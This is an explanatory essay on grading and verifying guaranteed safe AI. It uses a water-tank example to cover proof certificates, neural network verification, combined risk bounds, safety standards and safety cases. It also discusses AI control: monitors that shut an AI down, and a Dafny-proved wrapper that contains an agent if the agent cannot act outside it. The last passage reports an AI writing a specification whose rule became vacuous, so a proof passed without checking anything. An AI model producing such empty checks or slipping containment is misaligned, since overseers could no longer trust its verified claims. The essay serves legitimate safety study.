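Adding the probabilities this way gives a valid upper bound even if the failures are related, but the bound may be far above the true risk. If each failure lasted only one step, a single failure could raise the highest possible level from 94 to 98 litres, so an overflow would take at least two failures. If the failures were also independent, the probability of two or more in 1,000 steps would be just under one in two million. But a stuck pump tends to stay stuck, and then one failure is enough to flood an empty building. Without evidence about how the pump fails, the installer should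 report the bound of 10⁻³.

The bound rises with time and reaches 1 after a million steps, when it is no longer informative. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The installer could inspect the pump every 1,000 steps and give a new bound of 10⁻³ for the next period, although the total risk over the tank's life would keep growing.

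### Checking the proof

Engineers can check the tank proof by hand, but they need complicated programs, such as model checkers, to find larger proofs, and those programs have bugs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary programming errors, algorithms that turn out to be unsound, rounding errors and faults in the third-party software that model checkers rely on.

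A proof certificate lets the customer accept a result without trusting the program that found it. For the tank with the delayed gauge, the certificate could be the stronger statement about the gauge and the level. A small checker confirms that this statement holds at the start, that no step breaks it and that it rules out an overflow. If a bug in the larger program produces a false statement, the checker rejects it.

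Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. Since people need to understand only the checker, they conclude that V9 is enough for formal proofs. This makes V10's extra requirement, that humans can read the proof itself, largely redundant.

A short proof still has some value. Engineers may support a bound with an ordinary mathematical argument that no program can check, so somebody has to read it. A short proof also makes its assumptions easy to notice. For example, a reader who sees the claim that the water level "cannot rise" when the pump is off may think of rain. The same assumption would be much easier to miss in a proof of ten million lines.

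A more important gap in the scale is that V9 requires a sound bound but doesn't mention a certificate. It therefore covers both results that an independent checker has accepted and results from a program that is sound in theory but may contain bugs. Anyone who claims V9 should say which kind of result they have.

Even with a certificate, the customer has to trust the checker, the computer that runs it, and the world model. He also has to trust that the formal statement means what he thinks it means and that the controller in the building is the same as the one in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

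### Probabilistic model checking

The pump-failure bound came from simple addition. When failures, repairs and people's choices interact, engineers can use probabilistic model checking. They describe the system as a Markov decision process, which lists every state, the choices available in each state, and the probability of each result.

Here is a small model of the pump, with exaggerated probabilities to keep the arithmetic short.

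| State | What can happen next | Limit on flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Keeps working (80%), sticks (10%) or the caretaker retires it (10%) | 0.25 |
| Stuck, people drawing water or not | If they are, flood (20%) or retirement (80%); if not, flood (50%) or retirement (50%) | 0.50 |
| Retired | Stays retired | 0 |
| Flooded | Stays flooded | 1 |

The model doesn't include how often people draw water, so the program has to assume the worst choice in each state. It can start with a risk of 1 for the flooded state and 0 for the others, then repeatedly update each state from the average risk of the states that may follow. The risk for a working pump rises towards 0.25. But the method is unsound if the program stops as soon as an update changes this figure by less than 0.01, because it will then report about 0.22, which is too low.

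The right-hand column of the table is a certificate that catches this error. For each state, the checker takes the worst choice, averages the limits of the states that may follow, and confirms that the average is no higher than the state's own limit. For the working pump,

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.25,

so the limit passes. A limit of 0.30 would also pass, because it is sound but loose. A limit of 0.20 would fail, since the average would be 0.21.

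This check works because the average limit can never rise as the system runs. A flood has a limit of 1, so the probability of a flood can't be higher than the limit at the start. Reversing the check isn't enough to prove that the risk is *at least* some value. A retired pump stays retired, so a false claim that its flood risk is at least 1 would pass the reversed check. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add information showing that the system can reach the target.

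They proved that such certificates are sound using Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and generated a formally verified checker. They also extended Storm, an established model checker, to produce certificates, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. The certificates work for any finite Markov decision process.

These certificates bound the risk from every state. An older type, the Farkas certificate, covers only one starting state and one chosen bound, as *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. If the installer uses one to certify a tank that starts at 50 litres, she needs another for a tank that starts at 80.

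The number of states limits the method. A tank whose level is a whole number of litres from 0 to 100, with a pump that is either working or stuck, has 202 states. Ten such tanks have about 10²³ joint states, far too many to list.

### Verifying a neural network

A neural controller can receive any of infinitely many gauge readings, so a verifier has to reason about whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a network with two neurons reads the level x and orders

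ReLU(90 − x) − ReLU(86 − x)

litres, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The installer wants to prove that it never orders more than 4 litres for any level from 0 to 100.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the standard methods. Interval bound propagation needs the least computation and tracks only the range of each neuron. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 90 and the second's is between 0 and 86, so the order is at most 90 litres. This bound is sound but useless, because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same level.

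A method called CROWN tracks that dependence by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines. The first neuron is never above 0.9(100 − x). The second is never below λ(86 − x), where the verifier can choose any λ from 0 to 1. Choosing λ = 1 shows that the order is at most 14 litres. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best λ, here 0.9, which lowers the bound to 12.6 litres.

That is still above 4, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. Up to 86 litres, both neurons are active and their difference is exactly 4. Between 86 and 90, only the first is active, and the order is 90 − x, which is at most 4. Above 90, neither is active and the order is 0. Together, the cases prove that the order never exceeds 4. They also show that the pump is off at 90 litres and above, so the installer's earlier proof about the tank applies to this network.

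*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that branch and bound proves a property once it has verified every case, and refutes it as soon as it finds a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the share of levels it has verified still gives a V8 result.

Each neuron that can switch on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers can still finish when good bounds settle many cases at once.

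Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved peak memory in one test, but loosened the bounds of a deeper network by more than 700. Dividing only the stored weights cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. Such savings let larger networks fit in memory but don't reduce the number of cases.

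### How large are the networks?

An annual competition is the best guide to what these tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. These are some of the problems the tools were given.

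| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions at every state in a bounded space |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about turn advice over ranges of flight states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label when its pixels change slightly |
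| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The same, for changes to one pixel or more |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But 1,080 of the problems came from the sentence filters and only 18 from VGG16, so a tool could fail on every VGG16 problem and still score well overall.

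For the image classifiers, a proof usually covers only small changes to one picture, so proofs for two hundred pictures do not cover any others. Proofs that cover every state in a space exist mainly for much smaller networks. The transformers were also far from a modern language model, with two or three layers and about 60 per cent accuracy on a simple image test. The sentence filter works on the output of a language model, but the proof covers only the filter.

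Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 84 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label under tiny changes. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, classified 57 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove that 35 per cent would keep their correct label under those larger changes. On 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems across six networks, the tool had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

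Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample, often because of bugs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false "proof" only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer calls such a result "high-confidence but unsound".

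The developers of Vibecheck, the tool in second place, built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI that wrote most of the tool. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to supply proofs of its positive results, so that an independent checker could confirm them whether a person or an AI wrote the tool.

Rounding creates a further gap, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but real networks use rounded numbers. In 2026, the organisers gave points for counterexamples that missed the output limit by no more than 0.0001, but didn't let them overturn another tool's proof. A difference that small hardly matters for a water tank, but it can change a classifier's answer when two labels are almost tied.

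### Neural certificates

Besides verifying the controller's orders, the installer needs an invariant for the tank. She could find one by hand, but finding one for a drone with six state variables is much harder. Engineers can train a second network, called a neural certificate, to supply the invariant.

For example, the certificate may assign each state a number that is negative in a safe region and positive in every state where a failure has occurred. A verifier then looks for a state with a negative number that could be followed by a state with a positive one. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and try again. If it proves that no such state exists, a system that starts in a state with a negative number can never fail in the model. For the tank, the function "level minus 94" would work.

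The safety certificates in the 2026 competition cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Another set of problems, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the equations of flight with a network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to the drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Certificates can also cover random disturbances. The certificate's average value must then never rise, as with the limits in the pump model. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes controllers and certificates for systems that must, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The examples include a pendulum with two state variables and a noisy version of the Lorenz system, which has three. The Lorenz system is chaotic even without noise, so nobody can predict its exact path for long, but the certificate's guarantee doesn't depend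 on predicting it.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls for methods that scale better. It describes one alternative that uses the training samples to calculate a statistical guarantee instead of running the exhaustive check. This can handle systems without a known model, but the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, so strictly speaking it falls short of V9.

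### Can anyone prove things about a model that is too costly to run?

In the forum discussion of the 2024 paper, one critic doubted that proofs about a detailed world model would be workable. He argued that if a simulation takes too much computation to run on many inputs, engineers are unlikely to be able to prove anything about what it predicts.

The tank example shows that this doesn't always follow. Nobody could simulate all 6¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of draws, but a three-line proof covers them because it uses only how much the pump can add and when it is off. Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on this kind of abstraction. A simpler model can make verification easier, though its predictions may be less accurate.

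They also propose compositional reasoning, which divides a large proof into smaller ones about separate parts. The installer has already done this with the neural controller. One proof shows that the network orders at most 4 litres, and nothing at 90 or above. The tank proof uses only those two facts, so she can replace the network with any other that satisfies them.

Similarly, if no water flows between ten tanks, she can verify each one separately without listing their 10²³ joint states. If each has a flood risk of at most 10⁻³, the risk that any floods is at most 10⁻². If one tank drains into another, she also needs a limit on the flow between them. Many AI components have no formal specification that could supply such limits, but Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods for inferring them automatically. They also suggest replacing some neural networks with ordinary code that is easier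 to verify.

The reply works when safety depends on a few quantities that a simple model can include, such as the water level. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a new drug will harm a patient. A model that leaves out the details of human cells would have to classify almost every drug as possibly harmful, and a model that includes them might take too much computation to analyse. Proofs over whole state spaces have so far mostly covered systems with a few variables, so the critic has the stronger case for detailed models of people or economies.

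## How three grades combine into one claim

The tank now has a model, an overflow rule and a proof, but the residents mainly want to know how likely the water is to harm them. To answer, the installer has to combine what the three components establish. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a separate scale, allow developers to mix levels within one system, and give one formula for discounting a guarantee when the model may be wrong. But they give no general rule for turning a profile such as W3, S3, V9 into a statement about the real world.

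### Mixing levels within a system

Dalrymple and colleagues mention mixing grades only for world models. A developer may model the engineered parts of a system rigorously and its interactions with people more loosely. For the tank, a plumber might audit the limits on the pump and pipes (W3), while a trained simulator predicts how much water people will draw (W1).

Each claim about the system can then have its own W grade, but the system as a whole has no single one. The overflow proof uses only the audited limits, so its grade is W3. A claim that the tank will run dry on fewer than one night in a hundred depends on the demand forecasts, so its grade is W1. Grading each claim by the weakest part of the model that its proof uses seems the safest reading, though the paper doesn't state this rule.

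### Discounting for an imperfect model

The formula appears in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the controller obeys its specification in the model. The controller should then obey it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The tank model is wrong at a step if the water does something the model rules out, such as rising in the rain while the pump is off. The proof covers everything the model allows, so the tank can't overflow until the model has been wrong. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, the formula gives a probability of 0.99005 that the model is never wrong.

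Multiplying in this way requires an assumption which is missing from the footnote: the chance of an error at the next step must stay at or below ε however long the model has been right, as it does if the steps are independent. Suppose that at one of the next 1,000 steps, chosen at random, the fire brigade will test a hose that empties into the tank, making the model wrong. Beforehand, the chance of an error at each step is 0.001, so the formula gives a 37 per cent chance that the model stays right throughout. The true chance is zero, because the test is certain to take place. The assumption fails here because the longer the test has not happened, the more likely it is to happen at the next step.

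The union bound, which simply adds the probabilities, works without that assumption:

1 − nε.

This formula correctly gives 0 for the hose test. With ε = 10⁻⁵ it gives 0.99, almost the same as the original formula, so the installer loses very little by using it when nε is small.

Both bounds can be far too pessimistic. Rain that falls into a half-empty tank makes the model wrong but does no damage. Some errors are also permanent, so their chance doesn't grow with each step. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the plumber misread the height of the rim, and nothing else can go wrong, the model has a 95 per cent chance of being right for all 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.05, however, the union bound falls to 0 after 20 steps. The installer should count a permanent error once and multiply only the per-step chance of new errors by n.

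A model that assigns exact probabilities needs another definition of "wrong", because one surprising outcome doesn't refute it. ε can be the largest gap between the model's probability and the real one for any set of possible next levels. If this gap is at most ε at every step, whatever happened before, then the model's probability for any outcome over n steps is off by at most nε. So if the flood risk over n steps is proved to be q in the model, it is at most q + nε in the building.

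### Four ways to come to harm

The footnote's bound depends on the proof being correct and leaves out harm that the specification doesn't cover. A fuller bound accounts for the ways the water could harm somebody despite the guarantee.

Suppose it does. If the tank obeyed the rule throughout, the rule missed something. If the tank broke the rule, there are three explanations. Reality may have done something that the model excludes, or the verifier's result may have been false. If neither happened, the residents were unlucky, and the violation fell within the small probability that the proof allows. Since these cases cover everything,

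P(harm) ≤ P(M) + P(E) + q + P(G),

where M means that the model failed to cover reality, E that the verifier erred, q is the proved bound, and G means that harm came through a gap in the specification. The sum is valid even if the errors are related.

The values below are illustrative and cover 1,000 steps. The 0.1 per cent is the earlier bound for a pump that can stick, and the 1 per cent comes from ε = 10⁻⁵.

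| Source of risk | Example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails to cover reality | Rain falls into the open tank | 1% |
| The verifier errs | The proof checker has a bug | 0.0001% |
| The rule fails within the proved bound | The pump sticks | 0.1% |
| Harm occurs although the rule held | Bacteria grow in still water | 2% |
| Total | | About 3.1% |

Suppose the installer fits a pump that cannot stick and proves that the tank never overflows in the model. The proved bound falls from 0.1 per cent to zero, but the total falls only to about 3.0 per cent. A rule on water quality that halved the last risk would reduce the total to about 2.1 per cent. The total depends mostly on its largest term, so a better proof does little for the residents while the model and the specification account for nearly all of the risk.

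The grades don't supply these figures. A sound bound at V9 may be 90 per cent, and one W3 model could have a hundred times the error rate of another.

The total has no defensible figure unless every term has one. If the installer's only model is the simulator tested on ordinary evenings, the model term could be as high as 100 per cent for a controller that pumps at night, so the total doesn't rule out any probability of flooding. She can still make a conditional claim, such as "if the simulator is right, the tank floods with probability at most 0.1 per cent". This may help an engineer who plans to test the simulator, but a resident can't use it to judge how safe the building is.

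The sum allows for related errors, but the estimates that go into it can still be wrong for the same reason. An installer who forgets that the tank is outdoors may leave rain out of the model and rotting leaves out of the specification. She will then underestimate the two largest terms.

### Proofs undone by hardware

Attackers have broken verified systems through their hardware, which shows how the model can limit a proof. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. But in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change values in the neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer.

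Suppose the pump controller stores its cut-off level, 90 litres, as the binary number 01011010. If an attacker changes the third digit from 0 to 1, the number becomes 122, and the controller will keep pumping after the tank is full. The proof is still correct for the program as written, and an independent checker would accept it again. A shorter proof, at V10, wouldn't help either. The mistake is in the model term, because the model left out changes to memory that the program didn't make.

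The installer could store the cut-off in three places, have the controller use the value that at least two of them agree on, and extend the model to let at most one copy change between repairs. Some limit is necessary because no program could pass if any stored digit could change at any time. A proof that the tank stays safe under this model would cover the attack on a single copy, but she would still need evidence about how often two copies change together.

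Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious response, which Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. Engineers would start with simple sensors, actuators, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. The specification would include a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Proofs about larger systems would build on the proofs about their parts. This would rule out many attacks that software proofs ignore, but someone would still have to establish that the factory made each chip to the verified design.

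### Estimating how often the model is wrong

The most direct evidence about the model comes from running it alongside the real tank and counting the steps at which the water does something the model rules out. By the 3/n rule, the installer needs about 300,000 steps without a mismatch to claim ε = 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence. If each step lasts a minute, this takes seven months. Rain comes in spells, so the steps aren't independent, and seven dry months would provide almost no evidence about storms.

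The 95 per cent confidence is also awkward to fit into a sum of probabilities, since the method can give too low a limit one time in 20. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability theory, avoids this by giving a single probability. If the installer initially treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees N steps without a mismatch, the probability of at least one mismatch in the next n steps is

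n / (N + n + 1).

After 300,000 clean steps, the rule gives a 0.33 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. A different starting assumption would change that figure, and the rule still requires future steps to resemble past ones.

Somebody has to look for the omissions that the records can't reveal. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend giving this job to people who want to find flaws, first inside the organisation and then outside it. They compare the arrangement to a court, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution partly cancel out. In one of their examples, external reviewers of a missile-defence system found that it could launch by accident. Somebody involved in the review partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

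This search produces a list of flaws, but the installer also needs to know how many remain. Suppose a plumber finds ten omissions in the model, and an engineer, working separately, finds eight, including five of the plumber's ten. The engineer found half of the omissions the plumber found. If her eight are also half of all the omissions, there are about 16 in total. Together they have found 13, so about three remain. This estimate will be too low if both auditors tend to overlook the same things, and it doesn't measure how often the remaining omissions will matter.

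Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking language models for probabilities. They adapt the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting and combining expert judgements, by using language models in place of the experts. They argue that this makes an assessment easier to repeat and inspect than one by human experts. That helps an outsider who wants to know where the 1 per cent came from. But repeating an assessment can reproduce the same error, and models trained on similar text may overlook the same hazards.

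### Monitors, backups and short deployments

The installer can also reduce the risk from a faulty model without correcting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling the AI if the world stops behaving as the model predicts. A backup system then takes over.

Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of the model's errors in time to act, and the backup then prevents harm 99 per cent of the time. Together they prevent harm from about 89 per cent of the errors, so the model term falls from 1 to about 0.11 per cent, and the total from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent. A false alarm that stops the pump could leave the residents without water, and an installer who counts that as harm has to add a term for it.

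Whether the backup works depends on which error occurred. If the backup only switches off the pump, it is useless against rain, because the pump is already off when the tank is nearly full. A drain that opens at 98 litres would help against rain, a stuck pump or a fire hose, provided it could remove the water fast enough.

Some systems can't safely be switched off during use, such as a self-driving car's controller on a motorway. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the main system has to follow a long set of rules in the situations that its model covers. Monitors check whether the car is still in such a situation and are meant to hand control to a backup system before it leaves. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, and its model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car therefore has a broad guarantee for familiar conditions and a narrower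 one that should still hold in unfamiliar conditions.

Backups reduce the risk most when they fail independently of the main system. If two gauges each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If one in 20 of each gauge's failures comes from a power cut that disables both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. Marvin Rausand, a reliability researcher, says in his lecture slides that a protection layer is independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could disable it along with any other layer they rely on. A drain worked by a float could meet this standard, but one that uses the controller's gauge could not.

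It is hard to show that a monitor will detect an event nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Since nobody can test a model's ability to carry out unknown types of attack, the argument relied on detecting new types after release and taking the model offline within seven days. When they assumed some doubt about whether detection would be fast enough, their method required them to assess the resulting risk, but they had little to base this on because the attacks were unknown. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, which for the tank might mean a waterproof floor.

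Shorter deployments reduce the errors that accumulate over time. If the pump runs for 100 steps instead of 1,000, the model term falls to 0.1 per cent and the pump-failure term to 0.01 per cent. A bug in the proof checker can make the guarantee false from the first step, so its term stays the same. Whether the specification term falls depends on the hazard. The total is about 0.3 per cent if that term also falls to a tenth of its value, and about 2.1 per cent if it stays at 2 per cent.

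As with the regular pump inspections, ten deployments of 100 steps reduce the overall risk only if the installer checks something between them, such as the weather forecast, because running the same proof again will give the same answer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a short horizon also gives the verifier less future behaviour to analyse, so it may be able to prove a tighter bound.

### How older standards combine levels

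Engineers in other industries have rules for combining safety levels. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand list the target for each in *Concepts and Requirements*. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand should fail on fewer than one demand in 10, a SIL 2 function on fewer than one in 100, and so on up to fewer than one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

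These figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a valve that wears out. The standard has separate requirements for software and for systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, manufacture or operation. A function qualifies for a level only if it meets that level's requirements in all three categories, so its overall level is the lowest of the three.

The same rule doesn't automatically work for the W, S and V grades. A SIL 2 function has to meet requirements written for SIL 2 in every category, so the categories can be compared. Nobody designed W3, S3 and V9 to match, and the 3 in W3 has no common unit with the 3 in S3. Taking the weakest part also ignores how risks accumulate. Four independent risks of 1 per cent add up to a total risk of nearly 4 per cent.

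IEC 61508 has another rule for elements that back each other up. Each element has a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, which expresses confidence that its makers have avoided and controlled systematic failures. According to *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a page by the safety consultancy Kenexis, two elements of capability N can together count as N + 1 if a fault in one causes a failure only in combination with a fault in the other. Engineers must also show, through an analysis of common causes, that the elements are sufficiently independent. For example, the elements might use different technologies and working principles, and avoid shared power supplies or maintenance procedures.

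For example, a pump controller and a mechanical float valve, each with capability 1, could together reach capability 2. Two copies of the same controller normally could not, because a bug in one is also in the other. Engineers can't continue up the scale by adding more pairs. *Rationale*, a document from the chip manufacturer Microchip, says an element may be used in this way only once.

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, works in the opposite direction: it lets engineers divide one demanding requirement between redundant elements, each with a lower grade. The grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and dividing a requirement this way is called "ASIL decomposition". An unsigned online notebook, *ASIL Decomposition*, gives the example of a power-steering unit whose level-D requirement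 becomes two level-B requirements.

This also depends on independence. Each redundant requirement must be enough to achieve the safety goal by itself. As *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, if the elements that implement the requirements aren't sufficiently independent, each requirement keeps the original grade. The steering engineers would then have to build both parts to level D.

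The rule is easy to misuse. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped develop the standard, explains that the rule concerns systematic failures, not random hardware failures, and reports that some engineers have applied it in ways that don't fully match its intent. One likely reason is that designers want to add up the grades that components already have to reach the grade they need. Ward, Jesty and Rivett (2009), in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, complained that standards had until then presented such rules without any justification.

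Something similar might work within one component of guaranteed safe AI. Two teams could build separate world models of the building, and the controller could pump only when both models predict that the tank will stay safe. A modelling error would then cause a flood only if both models were wrong at once. But the independence condition would be hard to meet, because both teams may overlook the same thing, such as rain.

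The standards also give a reason to distrust the four-term sum. Leaving rain out of the model is a systematic failure, meaning one that recurs whenever the same conditions occur, until somebody corrects it. Kenexis quotes IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, on systematic safety integrity, which "cannot usually be quantified". An engineer who follows the standard would probably reject the installer's 1 per cent for the model and 2 per cent for the specification, and ask instead how she looked for mistakes. That seems right for most real systems, where the sum is most useful for showing which terms have evidence behind them. Its total deserves much less trust than the part that has been proved.

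### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers face the same problem when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to the seven-day claim, a small part of the cyberattack argument. The claim depended on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five days, and shutting the model down within one day after that.

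They gave these three steps illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and added four further probabilities for the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Multiplying all seven gave a confidence of about 0.2. Their more cautious method adds up the doubts, much like the four-term bound. Here the doubts totaled more than 1, which left a confidence of zero.

They then calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the claim would require each of seven equally reliable components to have a probability of about 99.3 per cent, whichever method they used. They expect this to be extremely difficult, especially for judgements about future events, and the fragment is only a small part of the full safety case. Reaching 95 per cent would be easy for the tank on the invented figures, but much harder for an AI whose safety depends on dozens of claims about people and organisations.

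Barrett and colleagues write that multiplying the claims' probabilities and adding their failure probabilities both assume the claims are independent. Only multiplication requires this, since the union bound allows addition even when claims are dependent. Their three steps are related, because the same budget and staff may support all of them. Addition, the more cautious method, is therefore better justified than they suggest.

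Under Assurance 2.0, if somebody doubts a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until the developer refutes the doubt or assesses and accepts the remaining risk. An unexamined doubt about the tank's roof would therefore leave the installer's overall claim unsupported, just as a missing term leaves the four-term sum without a total.

Adding up doubts can penalise thorough work. If the installer adds a term for memory faults, her total rises even though the building is no more dangerous, while a competitor who never thought of memory faults will report a lower figure. Barrett and colleagues rely on Bloomfield and Rushby's account of Assurance 2.0, which allows assessors to adjust the result in favour of a more careful argument, but such adjustments are subjective. A customer can guard against the problem by asking both installers for their lists of terms before comparing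 the totals.

Several arguments for the same claim can raise confidence if they rely on different evidence. The installer might prove that the controller never overfills the tank, and separately show that the drain can carry away more water than the pump and the heaviest recorded rain could supply. If the first argument has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong and the second a 5 per cent chance, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.15 per cent. If both arguments rely on the same plan of the building, a mistake in the plan could make both wrong, and that chance could be as high as 3 per cent.

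The installer can also choose how to report the result. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, much as a weather forecast differs from the forecaster's record of being right. She could report a total risk of 3.1 per cent, or she could report a flood risk of at most 0.1 per cent, state a separate doubt of 1 per cent about the model, and list the harms that her rule leaves out.

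The separate figures matter when many buildings use the same design, because one combined percentage would hide the difference between a few scattered floods and a flood in every building. If 10,000 buildings each have a 0.1 per cent risk of flooding from a sticking pump, about ten will flood, and an insurer can plan for that. If the shared model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that floods every building, the average is 100 floods, but the actual number would probably be either none or 10,000.

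## Which combinations are within reach

Engineers can reach high grades on all three scales today if the claim is narrow enough. For example, they can prove that a program never opens a forbidden file, whatever an AI asks it to do. They still rely on judgement and tests for broad claims such as "this assistant will do no serious harm".

Dalrymple and colleagues give W grades to several ways of building a world model, but don't give any working system a full profile. Most of the grades below are therefore our own, based on their definitions.

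| System and claim | Profile | Whose grades | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software wrapper lets an AI agent read only permitted files | W5, S3, V9 | Ours | Proved for one small framework |
| A controller keeps a simple physical system within safe limits | W3, S3, V9 | Ours; the paper gives hand-made models W4 or W5 | Proved for systems with a few variables |
| A translated program behaves like the original | W3, S3, V9 | Ours | Solved for some simple programs |
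| A guardrail that uses learned causal models blocks risky actions | W2, S4, V6 | W2 is the paper's, the rest ours | Small experiments |
| A general assistant does no serious harm | W0, S1 or S2, V1 to V4 | Ours | Current practice |
| A DNA screen rejects every sequence that could damage health | Would need W3, S6, V9 | Ours | An aim |

### Software that contains an AI

An AI agent acts through ordinary software, which takes the AI's output and opens the file or starts the tool named in it. Engineers can verify this software even when they can't verify the AI. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents.

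The Dafny proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. The procedure's declaration fixes only the type of action it returns, so the proof must hold for every action of that type, in any order, whatever the AI's training, abilities or aims. The proof shows that the framework reads only files inside one folder, starts only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

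A wrapper for the pump shows how such a proof works. The AI can order any number of litres, a, and the wrapper sends an amount e to the pump:

e = a if the gauge reads below 90 and 0 ≤ a ≤ 4,

e = 0 otherwise.

The rule to prove is that e is always between 0 and 4, and is 0 whenever the gauge reads 90 or more. If the wrapper passes the order on, the conditions in the first line hold, so the rule holds too. If it doesn't, e is 0, which the rule always allows. The same proof applies if the installer replaces the AI with a far more capable one.

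Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to a larger program in two stages. They first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions. They then compare it with a detailed model. The two start in matching states, and each step of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified one with the same action and a corresponding effect. Whenever the simplified model's effect obeys the rules, so does the detailed model's. By induction, the detailed model obeys the rules at every step.

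The result depends on what the researchers call effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the proof doesn't cover that connection. The proof also doesn't cover timing, concurrency or hardware. Users still have to trust the written rules, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw text into an action of the right type. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and when the researchers tested the Python version with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

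We grade the claim about the framework as W5 because it holds whatever the AI returns and whatever the files contain. It gets S3 because the rules are formal and narrow, although an AI helped write them from a template. It gets V9 because Dafny checks the proof. The claim that the agent never reads a private file is broader because it covers the whole computer. It depends on effect exclusivity, which somebody has to audit, so it can get at most W3.

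A proof can also succeed because its rule is empty. Moon and Varshney ran their AI-based system for writing specifications four times, on two agent programs. The template of safety rules had no field for document search, which was what one of the programs did. When the AI had access to the program's code, it left the nearest field blank. A rule such as "every recorded read is inside the folder" is true if nothing is ever recorded, so Dafny accepted the proof. The specification also passed three extra quality checks. When the researchers hid the code from the AI, it used the template's field to stand for the program's own field, and the rule was no longer empty.

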